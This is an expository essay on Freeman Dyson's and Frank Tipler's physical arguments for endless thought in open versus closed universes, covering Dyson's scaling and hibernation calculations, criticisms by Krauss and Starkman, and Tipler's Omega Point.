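# Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler on whether intelligence can last for ever in an open or a closed universe

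## Two possible universes, and the premises Dyson and Tipler share

The physicists Freeman Dyson and Frank Tipler disagreed about which kind of universe would let intelligent life last for ever. In *Time Without End* (1979), Dyson calculated that thinking beings could have infinitely many moments of experience in a universe that never stops expanding, using only a finite amount of energy. Tipler later concluded that intelligent life could last for ever only in a universe that stops expanding and collapses.

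Dyson (1923–2020) was an English-born mathematician and physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Finkbeiner (2021), in *Freeman J. Dyson*, also describes him as a nuclear engineer, military advisor, essayist and futurist. Tipler is a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans, trained in the branch of general relativity that studies space and time as a whole. He set out his case at book length in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994).

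### The universes of 1979

Distant galaxies are moving apart. In the simplest models of this expansion, gravity slows it, and the density of matter determines whether it ever stops. Above a certain critical density, the universe is closed, which means that its volume is finite and that it eventually stops expanding and collapses. Below that density, it is open, with infinite volume, and expands for ever. A universe at exactly the critical density is flat. It is also infinite, and its expansion slows towards zero but never stops. These models leave out dark energy, which speeds up expansion.

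Dyson worked with the closed and open cases. For the closed one he gives the radius R and the time t in terms of a parameter ψ that runs from 0 to 2π:

R = cT₀(1 − cos ψ), t = T₀(ψ − sin ψ)

Here c is the speed of light and T₀ is a constant that astronomers could in principle measure. The radius starts at zero, peaks when ψ = π, and returns to zero when ψ = 2π, so the closed universe lasts 2πT₀. Dyson put T₀ at 10 billion years or more and the total duration at around 100 billion years. In the open case, hyperbolic functions replace the sine and cosine, ψ has no upper limit, and the radius grows for ever.

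Most physicists who thought about the two futures found them equally bleak. Dyson summed up the choice as fried or frozen. In a closed universe, the collapse compresses the faint background radiation left over from the big bang and heats it without limit. Martin Rees had worked through this ending in 1969, and Dyson reluctantly agreed with him that burrowing into the Earth would prolong life by a few million years at most. An open universe grows cold. The last small stars burn out within about 10¹⁴ years, close encounters between stars strip away their planets by about 10¹⁵, and the galaxies have dispersed by 10¹⁹. Dyson wrote his lectures partly in reply to Steven Weinberg, who had closed *The First Three Minutes*, his 1977 book on the early universe, with the remark that the more comprehensible the universe seems, the more it also seems pointless.

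Observation had not settled whether the universe is open or closed. Dyson expected that it soon would, and he said he preferred an open universe because a closed one gave him claustrophobia.

### Known physics, portable minds and subjective time

Both men quote the same passage of Weinberg's book, in which he says that physicists' usual mistake is to take their own theories too lightly, and both apply it to the far future. Dyson assumes that the laws of physics do not change and that physicists already know the ones that matter. His evidence for the first assumption comes from a natural nuclear reactor that ran about two billion years ago in a uranium deposit at Oklo, in Gabon. The samarium left in the ore shows how readily one of its isotopes captured neutrons at the time. The ancient value matches the modern one so well that nuclear and electrical forces cannot have drifted by more than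 a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year, though he notes that gravity could have. He concedes that no experiment could support the second assumption. He names the proton as the weak point, because all matter would eventually dissolve into radiation if protons decayed. He supposes, on grounds of simplicity, that they don't.

Tipler trusts the equations as much as Dyson does, but Dyson starts from a universe and asks whether life could last in it, while Tipler starts from the postulate that life can go on for ever and works out what the universe must be like. He defends the postulate on the grounds that it is beautiful and that its rivals all end in extermination, which is thin support for a claim about nature. A reader who rejects the postulate can still get some use from his results by reading them as statements of what properties the universe must have if life is to last.

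Neither Dyson nor Tipler expects flesh to survive. Dyson asks whether consciousness depends on the particular molecules in a brain or only on how they are arranged, and so whether a copy of his brain with the same structure but made of other materials would think it was him. If the material matters, life needs warmth, liquid water and a steady supply of usable energy, and it ends when the limited supply in its galaxy runs out. Dyson, who calls himself a philosophical optimist, adopts the working hypothesis that only structure matters, but he offers no evidence for it.

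If that hypothesis is right, life can move into whatever body suits the conditions. Dyson mentions computers and the intelligent interstellar cloud of Fred Hoyle's novel *The Black Cloud*. He considers a cloud because it's possible that any lump of matter bigger than a dust grain will eventually collapse into a black hole, leaving only dust safe. In a 1978 interview with Davis, *Freeman Dyson on the Future of the Universe*, he imagined the grains as charged specks, perhaps of iron, pushing and pulling on one another with electric and magnetic forces. He admitted that he had no idea what would serve such a creature as a muscle or a nerve.

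Tipler's version of the premise is narrower. He holds that a person is a computer program run by the brain, so any sufficiently powerful computer could run the same person. He estimates that this would take about 10¹⁵ bits of memory and 10 trillion operations a second, and in 1994 he expected personal computers of that power by about 2030.

The narrower claim, that a mind is a program, is easier to attack. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's theorem, which says that any consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose concludes that human minds do something no program does, because a person can see that such a statement is true while a machine bound by the system cannot prove it. Tipler answers with an old joke about John Lucas, the Oxford philosopher who first made the argument. Take the sentence "John Lucas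 cannot consistently make this judgment." Everybody except Lucas can see that it is true, but nobody infers that Lucas has a different kind of mind. A computer could also print the sentence. The reply shows that being unable to judge one particular sentence proves little, but it does not show that a mind is a program. Penrose's objection matters less to Dyson, because a structural copy of a brain in some other material need not be a digital computer.

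Dyson and Tipler also agree that living for ever means having infinite subjective time, which Dyson counts in moments of consciousness, each lasting about a second for a human being. They don't use clock time as the measure, because a mind that slowed down enough could exist for infinitely many years and have only a few thoughts.

If a mind has r(t) thoughts per second at clock time t, its subjective lifetime is the integral of r(t) over all the clock time available. If r falls off as 1/t, the integral grows without limit, though very slowly, and the mind has infinitely many thoughts. If r falls off as 1/t², the total is finite even though clock time is unlimited. A mind can also have infinitely many thoughts in a universe that ends at time T, if its rate of thinking rises as 1/(T − t). It then has the same number of thoughts each time the remaining time halves.

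Measuring time by life's experience therefore rules out neither a universe that ends nor a cold one. Dyson and Tipler disagree about whether physics allows a mind to keep up the required rate. Dyson considered the closed case in 1979 and found that life could not speed up fast enough. Tipler uses the same measure, asking for infinite time "as experienced by life", but rejects Dyson's result.

### Will intelligence take over the matter of the universe?

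Dyson thought cosmologists were mistaken to leave living things out of their forecasts, as they usually do. He writes that nobody can calculate the long-range future of the universe in detail without including the effects of life and intelligence, which may come to guide its physical development for their own purposes. His most extravagant example concerns a closed universe, which he disliked. He asks whether, if ours turns out to be closed, intelligent beings could break it open by converting matter into radiation and directing the flow of energy on a cosmic scale, so that one part expands for ever while the rest collapses. He did not know, but thought there would be some ten billion years to investigate the question.

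He went further in his 1988 essay collection, *Infinite in All Directions*. Athenarium's *From superstrings to vibrant wings* quotes his suggestion that mind's tendency to "infiltrate and control matter is a law of nature". He adds that if our species dies out, others will be wiser or luckier. Horgan (2024) reports in *Freeman Dyson’s Disturbing Scientific Theology* that the same book says the whole universe might one day become a single great mind, and asks what mind will choose to do once it "informs and controls the universe". Dyson declines to answer, and in the longer extract in *Freeman Dyson on Theosis* he compares a human being guessing at such a mind's thoughts to a monarch butterfly guessing at ours, and says that science ends at this point and theology begins.

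The word "law" should not be taken too strictly, because Dyson gives this one no equation or rate, and his 1979 calculation does not use it. When Horgan pressed him in 1993 on another grand principle from the book, that the universe is built to be as interesting as possible, he called it a poetic fancy. He had also been cautious when Davis asked in their interview whether advanced civilisations would go on using more and more energy. Davis thought Dyson had assumed this in his well-known idea of a shell around a star, built from a dismantled planet, that would catch most of the star's light. Dyson said that he hadn't. He had been asking what astronomers could detect, and there might be many advanced civilisations that never handle energy on that scale.

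Tipler's mechanism begins with the Sun, which is slowly brightening. By the estimates in Tipler's book, the Earth's surface will be unfit for life in roughly 900 million to 1.5 billion years, and the Sun will swallow the planet in about 7 billion, so any life that stays on Earth will die.

Tipler's solution is a machine he calls a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who outlined how a machine might build any object, including itself. The probe carries a computer with human-level intelligence, because radio orders from home would take years to arrive. It reaches a nearby star, mines the asteroids there, builds several copies of itself and sends them to other stars, where they do the same. Whoever launches the first probe therefore pays for only one machine to reach the whole Galaxy. Tipler suggests the probe could also settle the places it reaches, either by assembling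 human egg cells from stored genetic sequences and having robot nannies raise the children, or by carrying people as programs. If it could store one bit per atom, a payload of 100 grams would hold a simulated city of 10,000 people.

How long this takes depends on the speed of travel. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, says that a probe using present-day rockets would take 40,000 years to reach the nearest star, and that its descendants would occupy every star system in the Galaxy within 100 million years. The second figure looks too small, because the nearest star is 4.3 light-years away and the Galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. At that pace the probes would need about 900 million years to cross it, without counting the stops for copying. The error matters little, given how long the stars will last. For probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, Tipler's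 figure is a few million years. In the 1994 book, one-kilogram probes pushed by laser beams travel at nine-tenths of the speed of light, spend fifty years at each stop and fill the Galaxy in about 600,000 years.

Life next takes its planet apart so that it can use all of the material, rather than only the air and the top few kilometres of rock. Tipler cites Dyson for the claim that this is feasible over a few million years. Life then does the same to the other planets and the Sun, then the rest of the Galaxy, then the clusters of galaxies beyond. Tipler likens the process to a horde of locusts. He argues that no government could stop it, since orders cannot travel faster than light, and that a limit on how much matter life may convert into energy would only doom life to run out of energy.

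Even if all this is possible, it might not happen. Tipler argued in 1994 that life must take natural structures apart to survive, and therefore will. That conclusion does not follow, and he himself pointed out in 2007 that nearly every species that has ever lived is extinct without descendants. To fill the gap, he postulated in his 1994 book that life lasts for ever, and argued in his 2007 article that the laws of physics require it to.

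If intelligent species spread like this, an older one should have reached us by now, and astronomers should see galaxies being dismantled, but they see none. Tipler takes this to mean that intelligence is extremely rare. He cites evolutionary biologists, including Francisco Ayala, who put the chance of an intelligent species evolving on a planet that already has single-celled life at less than one in 10 to the power of a million. But astronomers would also see no galaxies being dismantled if intelligent species were fairly common and most of them stayed at home or died out early, so the observation does not support the takeover premise.

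The premise matters far less to Dyson's argument than to Tipler's. Dyson found that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in eight hours, by slowing down and resting as the universe cools. One galaxy could support a society 10²⁴ times as complex. The members of such a society might want to spread out, and Dyson plainly hoped they would, since an open universe keeps bringing new galaxies into view and he thought distant societies could stay in touch by radio. But his calculation would give the same result if they never left home.

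In Tipler's closed universe, the energy for the last stages of life comes from the collapse itself, but only if the collapse goes faster in some directions than in others. The difference will not be large enough unless life pushes the collapse. Tipler thinks the push can be tiny, because the equations of a collapsing universe are chaotic, so small disturbances grow exponentially. The Earth's position along its orbit is chaotic in the same way, with a disturbance doubling about every 3.5 million years. If a butterfly moves one metre to another flower, it shifts the Earth by perhaps 10⁻²⁸ metres. After some 130 doublings, or nearly 500 million years, the Earth is on the other side of the Sun from where it would have been.

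Small pushes in different places can cancel out, though, as a second butterfly on the far side of the planet can cancel the effect of the first. The pushes add up only if they go the same way everywhere, so in Tipler's scheme, life must fill the entire universe by about the time the expansion stops in order to make them. In his simulation, life occupies about 90 per cent of the universe after 10¹⁸ years, when the universe is close to its maximum size, and fills the rest once the contraction is under way. A civilisation that stopped at the edge of its own galaxy would be comfortable for a very long time but would then burn with everything else. Dyson's scheme for breaking open a closed universe was meant to avoid the same fate, and he never suggested that an open universe would need any such intervention.

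## Dyson's case for endless thought in an open universe

An open universe cools for ever, and Dyson thought the cold would help life survive. In a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Survival in an older and colder universe*, he explained that life needs signals that stand out from the background noise, however little energy they carry. Noise fades as the temperature falls, so a colder creature can use fainter signals. Less energy is available in the cold, but the amount life needs falls faster.

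### Thinking more slowly and more cheaply

Dyson's calculation rests on what he calls the biological scaling hypothesis. Suppose someone copies a living creature, quantum state by quantum state, so that every energy in the copy is λ times the energy in the original. In symbols,

H_c = λUHU⁻¹

Here H is the Hamiltonian, which determines a system's energies and how it changes over time, and U translates the original's states into the copy's. Under the hypothesis, if the copy's surroundings are also at λ times the original temperature, the copy is alive and has the same experiences, but all its vital functions run at λ times their original speed. A creature built for 3 degrees above absolute zero (3 K) would have the same thoughts as one built for 300 K, but a hundred times more slowly.

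Quantum mechanics makes the hypothesis plausible, because a system's energies determine how fast it changes, but Dyson concedes that no experiment can test it. The hypothesis compares a series of lizards, each built for its own temperature. It does not describe the cooling of an existing lizard, which slows exponentially as it gets colder. The colder lizards in the series would need different parts, because the mass and charge of the electron are fixed and nobody could turn down the energies in ordinary flesh.

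Two rules follow. The speed of thought is proportional to the temperature θ, so subjective time is

u = f ∫ θ dt

where f is set so that a human being at 300 K has one moment of consciousness per second. Each moment also produces a fixed amount of entropy, Q, which Dyson measures in bits and calls the creature's complexity. The energy needed to get rid of a bit of entropy as heat is proportional to temperature. A moment of consciousness therefore costs energy in proportion to θ, and the power needed to stay alive is proportional to θ²:

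m = kfQθ²

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A person gives off about 200 watts at 300 K, which makes Q about 10²³ bits. For the whole human species, Dyson puts it at 10³³.

The physicists Katherine Freese and William Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* (2002), derive the rule for speed differently. The less energy a quantum system has, the longer it takes to change state, and the typical energy at temperature θ is kθ. The maximum number of changes per second is therefore proportional to θ.

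If the temperature falls with time t as t to the power −p, the number of thoughts is infinite when p is at most 1, and the energy used is finite when p is more than ½. Any p above ½ and no greater than 1 therefore seems to allow endless thought on a finite amount of energy.

### Waste heat and hibernation

But a living thing must also get rid of its waste heat, and in empty space it can do so only by radiation. Dyson proves that a body containing N electrons at temperature θ can radiate heat at a rate at most proportional to Nθ³. As the creature cools, this limit falls faster than the rate at which it produces heat, which is proportional to θ². Below a certain temperature, it therefore produces more heat than it can radiate.

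Dyson puts this minimum at Q/N times 10⁻¹² K. The constants in his formula give Q/N times about 0.007 K, so he seems to have made an error of a factor of about 10¹⁰. This doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the minimum being above zero. For present-day humanity using the electrons in the Earth's biosphere, the corrected figure is around 10⁻¹¹ K. A society that can cool no further uses energy at a constant rate, so it eventually exhausts any finite store.

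Dyson's solution is for the society to hibernate, thinking for only a fraction g of the time while its radiator stays at temperature θ and gives off heat continuously. Average heat production drops to kfQgθ². If g falls in proportion to θ, heat production also falls as θ³, and the radiator can remove the heat indefinitely.

In his worked example, θ and g both fall as t^(−3/8). The average rate of thinking is proportional to gθ, or t^(−3/4), so subjective time grows without limit, as t^(1/4). Power is proportional to gθ², or t^(−9/8), so the total energy used over all future time is finite. Any exponent between 1/3 and 1/2 would also work in place of 3/8. The society must also stay warmer than the background radiation, or it could not get rid of its heat. It can do this easily because the background temperature in an open universe eventually falls as 1/t.

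When the universe is a hundred million times its present age, the society's temperature is 0.3 K. It is awake for a thousandth of the time and thinks at a thousandth of its original speed when awake. It therefore has a millionth as many thoughts per year as at the start, and uses a billionth of the power.

The total energy the society would use, from now to eternity, is eight times what it would use at its present rate over the present age of the universe. For a society as complex as humanity, that comes to 6 × 10³⁷ erg. Dyson equates this to eight hours of the Sun's output, but the Sun gives off that much in a little over four. The energy figure includes only the heat from human bodies, not industry.

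Tipler calls Dyson's measure of complexity arbitrary, because most of the heat a person gives off comes from keeping the body warm. He also sees no reason why speed and power should follow Dyson's rules in general. Counting only the energy used for thought would just make the total smaller. The exact rule for speed matters less than it appears to, because hibernation lets a creature think more slowly on average than it does when awake. If each thought uses energy in proportion to the temperature θ, and the body can shed heat in proportion to θ³, the creature can sustain an average rate of thought proportional to θ². This is the rate in Dyson's example, and a creature can reach it as long as its waking speed falls no faster than θ². Tipler accepts that the minimum energy for storing a bit is proportional to temperature, and concedes that in a flat universe a finite amount of energy is enough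 to process infinitely many bits.

### Broken clocks and frozen minds

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, physicists at Case Western Reserve University, made the best-known attack on the scheme in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (preprint 1999, published 2000). They accept the scaling hypothesis for the sake of argument and agree that a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, but they deny that it can hibernate for ever.

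A sleeping society needs an alarm clock. If the clock obeys the scaling hypothesis, it has a complexity and a minimum temperature, and running it uses up the energy store. A clock made of finitely many particles will also eventually break, and nobody will be awake to repair it.

Dyson's own figures make this problem worse. He calculated that atoms in a cold solid slip past one another by quantum tunnelling, so that over 10⁶⁵ years even rock flows like a liquid. In his example, the sleeps must grow longer for each waking spell to have room for one complete thought. By the time the universe is about 10¹⁰⁷ years old, a single sleep would last more than 10⁶⁵ years, and a solid clock would lose its shape before it could go off. The society would need another kind of clock, and the risk of failure would have to shrink quickly enough from one sleep to the next, since infinitely many equal risks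 add up to certain failure. Nobody has shown that both conditions can be met.

Krauss and Starkman also question whether the radiator would keep working. A finite body can radiate only by dropping from one energy level to a lower one. Once the typical energy of heat is much smaller than the gaps between levels, radiation almost stops. The body could avoid this by growing as the universe expands, but they note that this "presents its own challenges".

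Krauss and Starkman's most general argument concerns computation. A computer that runs slowly enough, in contact with its surroundings, can in principle compute with almost no waste heat. But it has to erase memory to take in anything new, and erasing information always gives off heat. Each erasure leaves the system in a lower energy state, so erasing for ever would require infinitely many states, which a finite system doesn't have. A mind could keep rearranging the same data for ever, but Krauss and Starkman do not count that as life. They still allow that creatures with our metabolism could last more than 10⁵⁰ years.

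### Dyson's cloud of dust

After two years of friendly argument by e-mail, Dyson concluded in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001) that both sides were right about different kinds of life. Digital life processes information in discrete units, like a computer's zeros and ones, while analog life uses quantities that vary continuously, like lengths on a slide rule. Dyson thought analog life could survive, but he granted that digital life must die, because the gaps between its discrete states stay the same while the temperature falls.

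His example is again Hoyle's black cloud. In the far future, every grain of dust in the cloud is frozen into its lowest energy state, but the grains still move about, and the energy of that motion determines the cloud's temperature. Electric and gravitational energies vary inversely with distance, so the cloud has to expand as it cools. If the cloud has width L, each grain can move within a volume proportional to L³. The grain's energy falls as 1/L, so its momentum falls as L^(−1/2), and the range of momentum in three dimensions falls as L^(−3/2). The number of quantum states open to the grain is proportional to the volume times the momentum range, so it grows as L^(3/2). The cloud therefore gains states as it cools and never reaches a lowest one.

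This is a good answer to the claim that a finite system has finitely many states. The claim is true of a system confined to a fixed volume, but a finite amount of matter can spread through a growing one. The labels "analog" and "digital" are therefore slightly misleading, because the additional states come mostly from the growth in size. Pierre Noyes and James Lindesay make much the same point in *Scientific Eschatology*, where they say that an ever-growing memory needs a system whose entropy has no upper limit. They find that Dyson's expanding universe allows such a system, but warn that building the memory could be daunting.

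Freese and Kinney also reject the argument that life must run out of states, but for a different reason. They argue that the size of the observable region sets the lowest energy a system can reach, so new, lower states keep appearing if that region keeps growing. They call this argument speculative. They also say that in an accelerating universe a finite system can store only finitely many memories, because it cannot bring in new material. Dyson's cloud needs no new material, as long as it has room to expand.

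The reply is still far from a design. Counting a cloud's states shows how much information it could hold, but Dyson does not explain how the cloud would record that information, read it back or correct errors. The cloud might also be hard to hold together. Dyson calculated that galaxies lose most of their stars through chance encounters, and a cloud could lose its grains in a similar way unless it spent energy on keeping them. The reply also does not solve the problem with the alarm clock.

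### Tipler on signals and storage

Tipler's objections to an open universe start from his requirements for an endless life. A computer with a finite memory that runs for ever must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. Tipler counts this as a finite life, however long it lasts, so he requires the amount of stored information to grow without limit. He also requires the parts of the living system to stay in contact. Dyson wanted much the same, and wrote that immortality hardly seemed worthwhile if one had to erase all trace of one's origins to make room for new experience.

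Tipler accepts that thermodynamics allows endless processing in both flat and open universes. In *Indefinite Information Processing in Ever-expanding Universes* (2003), John Barrow, who has often worked with Tipler, and Sigbjørn Hervik go further. They show that an open universe without dark energy provides an unending supply of power if it expands at different rates in different directions, however small the difference. Radiation cools faster in some directions than in others, and an engine can run on the difference in temperature. Barrow and Hervik do not address storage.

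Tipler argues that communication fails in a flat universe. Life has to spread its processing over larger and larger volumes, and expansion stretches the signals that cross them, so communicating would eventually take more energy than life has.

Dyson calculated how much energy two societies would need to keep in touch by radio. Expansion carries them apart and weakens each signal. But they can move to lower frequencies, where each photon takes less energy, and a receiver tuned to a narrower band catches more photons. Together, these changes make up for the growing distance, so the total number of bits received grows without limit while the total energy used stays finite. If the transmitter and receiver each contain a kilogram of electrons, a permanent link needs about a billion watt-years, roughly what a large power station produces in a year. The energy of one star like the Sun would be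 enough for links to all of the 10²² stars in the surrounding region, out to where light arrives stretched to about 2.7 times its original wavelength. The energy needed rises exponentially with distance, so messages to more distant societies would have to go through relays.

Dyson had not designed the equipment, and his answer to whether communication can last for ever was "maybe". The messages would also come extremely slowly, since their total grows only as the square root of the logarithm of time.

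Dyson's calculation also works for a flat universe, although he did not apply it to one himself. Expansion there keeps slowing down, so the later a signal is sent between the same two galaxies, the less it is stretched. His equations therefore still give unlimited messages for a finite amount of energy. Tipler's objection can therefore apply only to a society that keeps spreading to more distant galaxies, which Dyson's society does not need to do.

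Tipler objects that in an open universe everything flies apart too fast for life to build the larger and larger structures it would need to store unlimited information. Dyson agrees that a digital memory made from a fixed number of atoms has a fixed capacity, but suggests storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars instead. As the universe expands, the angle can be measured to more digits, so the amount of information it can hold grows as the logarithm of time. Writing to such a memory would be harder than reading it, because somebody would have to move a star very precisely. The dust cloud is a more practical version, in which every grain can hold another one and a half bits each time the cloud doubles in width.

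A memory that grows only as log t is enough to avoid repetition. Each extra bit doubles the number of states the memory can be in, so that number grows as a power of t. If the cloud cools as in Dyson's worked example, its width grows as t^(3/8), and the number of states available to a single grain grows as t^(9/16). The number of thoughts grows only as t^(1/4), so the cloud need never run out of new states. But the share of its thoughts that it can record permanently shrinks towards zero. Dyson admits that an analog memory severely limits how fast life can gain lasting knowledge.

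The storage objection, like the argument about finite systems, therefore depends on whether minds are digital or analog. Minds that store information in a fixed number of discrete parts will run out of room, as Tipler says and Dyson concedes, but minds that can use positions and angles, and measure them more and more finely, will not. Tipler thinks a person is a computer program, so the digital case is the natural one for him. Dyson did not know which kind of mind we have. He wrote that genes are digital, but that nobody knows how the brain stores its memories, and that the brain may be partly analog.

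### The minds Dyson expected

Dyson thought that if the brain is partly analog, copying a person into a digital computer might lose some of our finer feelings, and he had no wish to try it. He would always choose a black cloud over a silicon chip. But he didn't expect everyone to end up in the same form. Evolution takes about a million years to produce a new species, and it took less than ten billion years to get from the first slime to human beings. He could see no limit to the variety that another ten billion years might bring.

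These minds would think very slowly by our standards and live very far apart, but they would still have things to study. In Dyson's open universe, the number of visible galaxies grows as t², while the apparent width of each shrinks as 1/t. The two effects cancel, so galaxies always just fill the sky for anyone whose eyes can adjust to ever longer wavelengths. Physical events also continue. The largest black holes take up to 10¹⁰⁰ years to evaporate, and each ends in a burst of radiation. After about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ years, nuclear reactions will have turned all ordinary matter into iron.

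Dyson compared this future with Gödel's theorem, hoping that physics and astronomy would prove as inexhaustible as mathematics. He expected that as distant societies improved their radios, so many galaxies would come within reach that it would become harder to decide which messages to ignore.

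## Tipler's case for endless thought in a closed universe

Dyson also applied his rules to a closed universe, where the danger is heat. To have infinitely many thoughts, a mind there would have to think faster and faster as the end approached. Dyson calculated that no mind could do this and went back to the open universe "with a feeling of relief". Tipler thinks the calculation rests on a mistaken assumption about how a universe collapses.

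### What Dyson's calculation leaves open

Let τ be the time left before the final singularity, the state of infinite density and temperature in which a collapsing universe ends. In Dyson's model, the radius shrinks as τ^(2/3) near the end. The temperature of the background radiation is inversely proportional to the radius, so it grows as τ^(−2/3). A living thing still has to stay at least that hot to shed its waste heat.

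Suppose the mind stays only just hotter than the radiation, so that its temperature is proportional to τ^(−2/3), where τ is the time left before the final collapse. Its speed of thought is proportional to its temperature, so the subjective time it has left is proportional to the integral of τ^(−2/3), which is 3τ^(1/3), a finite amount. The power it needs is proportional to the square of its temperature, or τ^(−4/3), and the integral of that is infinite, so the mind would need infinite energy for a finite number of thoughts. Dyson's model ignores radiation pressure, which becomes important near the end and changes the temperature law to τ^(−1/2), but the result is the same.

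Dyson then considers a mind that heats up faster than its surroundings. He points out that it would still need infinite energy, and concludes that biological clocks "can never speed up fast enough". The calculation doesn't support that wording, because the clocks can speed up fast enough if the energy supply is unlimited. If the mind's temperature rises as 1/τ, so does its speed of thought, which is enough for infinitely many thoughts. The power it needs rises as 1/τ², so the total energy it has used grows as 1/τ.

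### Power from an uneven collapse

Tipler drops Dyson's scaling rules and counts bits of information directly. Storing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy, proportional to the temperature T. If life has power P available, the number of bits it can store between now and the end is therefore proportional to

∫ (P/T) dt

and Tipler requires this integral to be infinite. In Dyson's model, that means P must rise at least as fast as τ^(−5/3), compared with τ^(−2) for the fast-heating mind under Dyson's rules. Counting bits makes thought cheaper, but the total is still infinite, so Tipler has to find an unlimited source of energy.

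In Tipler's account, the energy ultimately comes from the collapse of the universe. He argues that the universe will shrink at different rates in different directions, an effect called shear, because the even collapse that Dyson assumed is very unstable and therefore very unlikely. Radiation travelling along the fastest-shrinking direction becomes the hottest, and an engine can run on the temperature difference, as in Barrow and Hervik's expanding universe. According to Tipler, the radiation's temperature along each direction is inversely proportional to the universe's size in that direction. If one direction is a tenth as long as the others, radiation along it is ten times as hot, and a perfect engine could turn nine-tenths of the heat it absorbed into useful work. The available energy grows without limit as the universe shrinks to nothing.

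In most closed universes, the shear is too weak to supply enough power. The exception is a Taub universe, which Tipler names after Abraham Taub, the mathematician who discovered this kind of solution. It collapses in one direction while the other two stay about the same size, like a ball flattening into a disc. In Tipler's illustration, the poles of the ball keep getting hotter while the equator stays at the same temperature. This collapse is unstable, so if left alone, the universe would flatten briefly, become rounder again, and then flatten along a different axis. Life would have to keep the flattening going with the small, coordinated pushes that Tipler thinks chaos makes possible.

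This is also why Tipler rejects Dyson's idea of breaking a closed universe open. He says he can prove that once such a universe starts to collapse, every part of it shrinks to zero volume in a finite time, if gravity always attracts and the laws of physics are deterministic. Life would not want to escape anyway, since it would lose its source of power.

### Three conditions, and a single end point

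Unlimited energy is not enough for endless life as Tipler defines it. He sets three conditions, which use the idea of a worldline, the path of an object through space and time:

1. Information processing continues along at least one worldline until the end of time.
2. The total amount of information processed, in the region that can send signals to that worldline, is infinite.
3. The amount of information stored in that region grows without limit as the end approaches.

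The growing store of information keeps life from repeating itself. Dyson's dust cloud gets new states by spreading out in space, which is impossible in a shrinking universe. Life in Tipler's universe would instead record information in states of higher and higher energy, which become available as the temperature rises. For this to work, the number of states available to particles must keep growing with energy, though no faster than the cube of the energy.

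The need to exchange signals causes more trouble, because almost all closed universes have event horizons, boundaries beyond which no signal can reach a given observer. In Dyson's model, light travels round the universe through an angle equal to the change in the parameter ψ, which reaches 2π at the end. Light that sets out at the big bang reaches the opposite side at maximum expansion. When ψ is 0.1 short of 2π, a signal can get only about a sixtieth of the way round before the end. If the constant T₀ is 10 billion years, this happens about 1.7 million years before the end. Places farther apart than that can never communicate again, and the distance a signal can cover keeps shrinking. Tipler compares the final stage to a brain whose two sides can no longer communicate.

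Removing the horizons makes the universe end in a single point, in Roger Penrose's sense. Penrose counts two endless worldlines as ending at the same point if they have the same past light cone, meaning that exactly the same events could have sent them a signal. In Dyson's closed universe, worldlines in different places have different past light cones, so the end consists of many points. If light can pass back and forth between every pair of worldlines infinitely many times, they all have the same past light cone and the end is one point.

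Tipler calls it the Omega Point, after an idea of the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Teilhard expected human minds to merge into a higher being, partly because people on a round, finite Earth cannot keep spreading out and must deal with one another. Tipler makes the same argument about a closed universe.

A Taub collapse removes the horizons only along the shrinking axis, where light can circle the universe endlessly. While studying the beginning of the universe, the American physicist Charles Misner had suggested a way to remove them in all three directions. The universe would flatten along one axis until light had gone all the way round, become rounder, then flatten along the second axis and later the third, and repeat the cycle for ever. For light to go round once, the shrinking axis has to contract by a factor of about 70. Misner gave the idea up because a universe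 would be extremely unlikely to go from one such extreme collapse to another by itself. Tipler revives it by proposing that life would steer the universe from each collapse to the next.

Life would need to occupy the whole universe to do this. If it tried to control a smaller region, horizons would form and trap it in a part that shrank much faster than the rest. It would also need to finish spreading in time. In a universe whose gravity comes mainly from matter, a fast spacecraft could reach the far side just after the collapse begins. If the gravity came mainly from radiation, the spacecraft would get only halfway by then, and life could not take control at the crucial moment.

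### Could anything compute, and could anyone steer?

Milan Ćirković's bibliography of research on the far future, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, lists Tipler's book as its most controversial entry. Much of the criticism concerns the heat of the collapsing universe. The philosopher Graham Oppy describes the last stages of a typical collapse in *Physical Eschatology*. With about 10 million years left, the background radiation is near the freezing point of water, and about 4 million years later it passes the boiling point. Stars evaporate in the last million years. Atoms break up in the last few thousand years, atomic nuclei in the last three minutes, and protons and neutrons in the last microsecond. Oppy concludes that no structure could survive the final few minutes.

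The cosmologist George Ellis made the same objection in a review of Tipler's book for *Nature*. He argued that such temperatures would rule out "the reliable storage of complex biological information" and any controlled processing of it. Oppy quotes the review in *Colonising the Galaxies*.

Tipler would agree that nothing made of atoms could survive, but he holds that life is a pattern of information that can move to any available material. His measure of the energy needed to store a bit also accounts for the rising temperature. But an available state is useful as memory only if it stays unchanged until it is read, and in a gas of colliding quarks and radiation, each collision changes the states of the particles involved. Dyson also counted the states of his cloud without explaining how it would use them, though the cloud would at least have cold and quiet surroundings.

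The problem gets worse closer to the end. In Tipler's simulation, life has nearly filled the universe after 10¹⁸ years, when the universe is something like 10¹⁸ light-years across. It must then shrink by a factor of nearly 10⁶⁹ to reach the Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, where physicists expect the ordinary description of space to fail. If each complete cycle of Misner's scheme shrinks every axis by a factor of 70, only about 37 cycles fit into that contraction. The infinitely many others would have to happen at sizes below the Planck length. Tipler accepts this, saying in an interview with Horgan (2024), *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that almost all the computation will take place when the universe is smaller than that.

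In a 1992 article, *The ultimate fate of life in universes which undergo inflation*, Tipler had argued that quantum gravity lets life become more complex without limit below the Planck length, provided the wave function of the universe meets a particular boundary condition. He told Horgan that physicists had solved quantum gravity in the 1960s, and that in a nearly flat universe ordinary physics on large scales holds arbitrarily close to the singularity. But nobody has tested a theory of quantum gravity under anything like these conditions, so his claim that life could be infinite depends on physics much less secure than the thermodynamics he began with.

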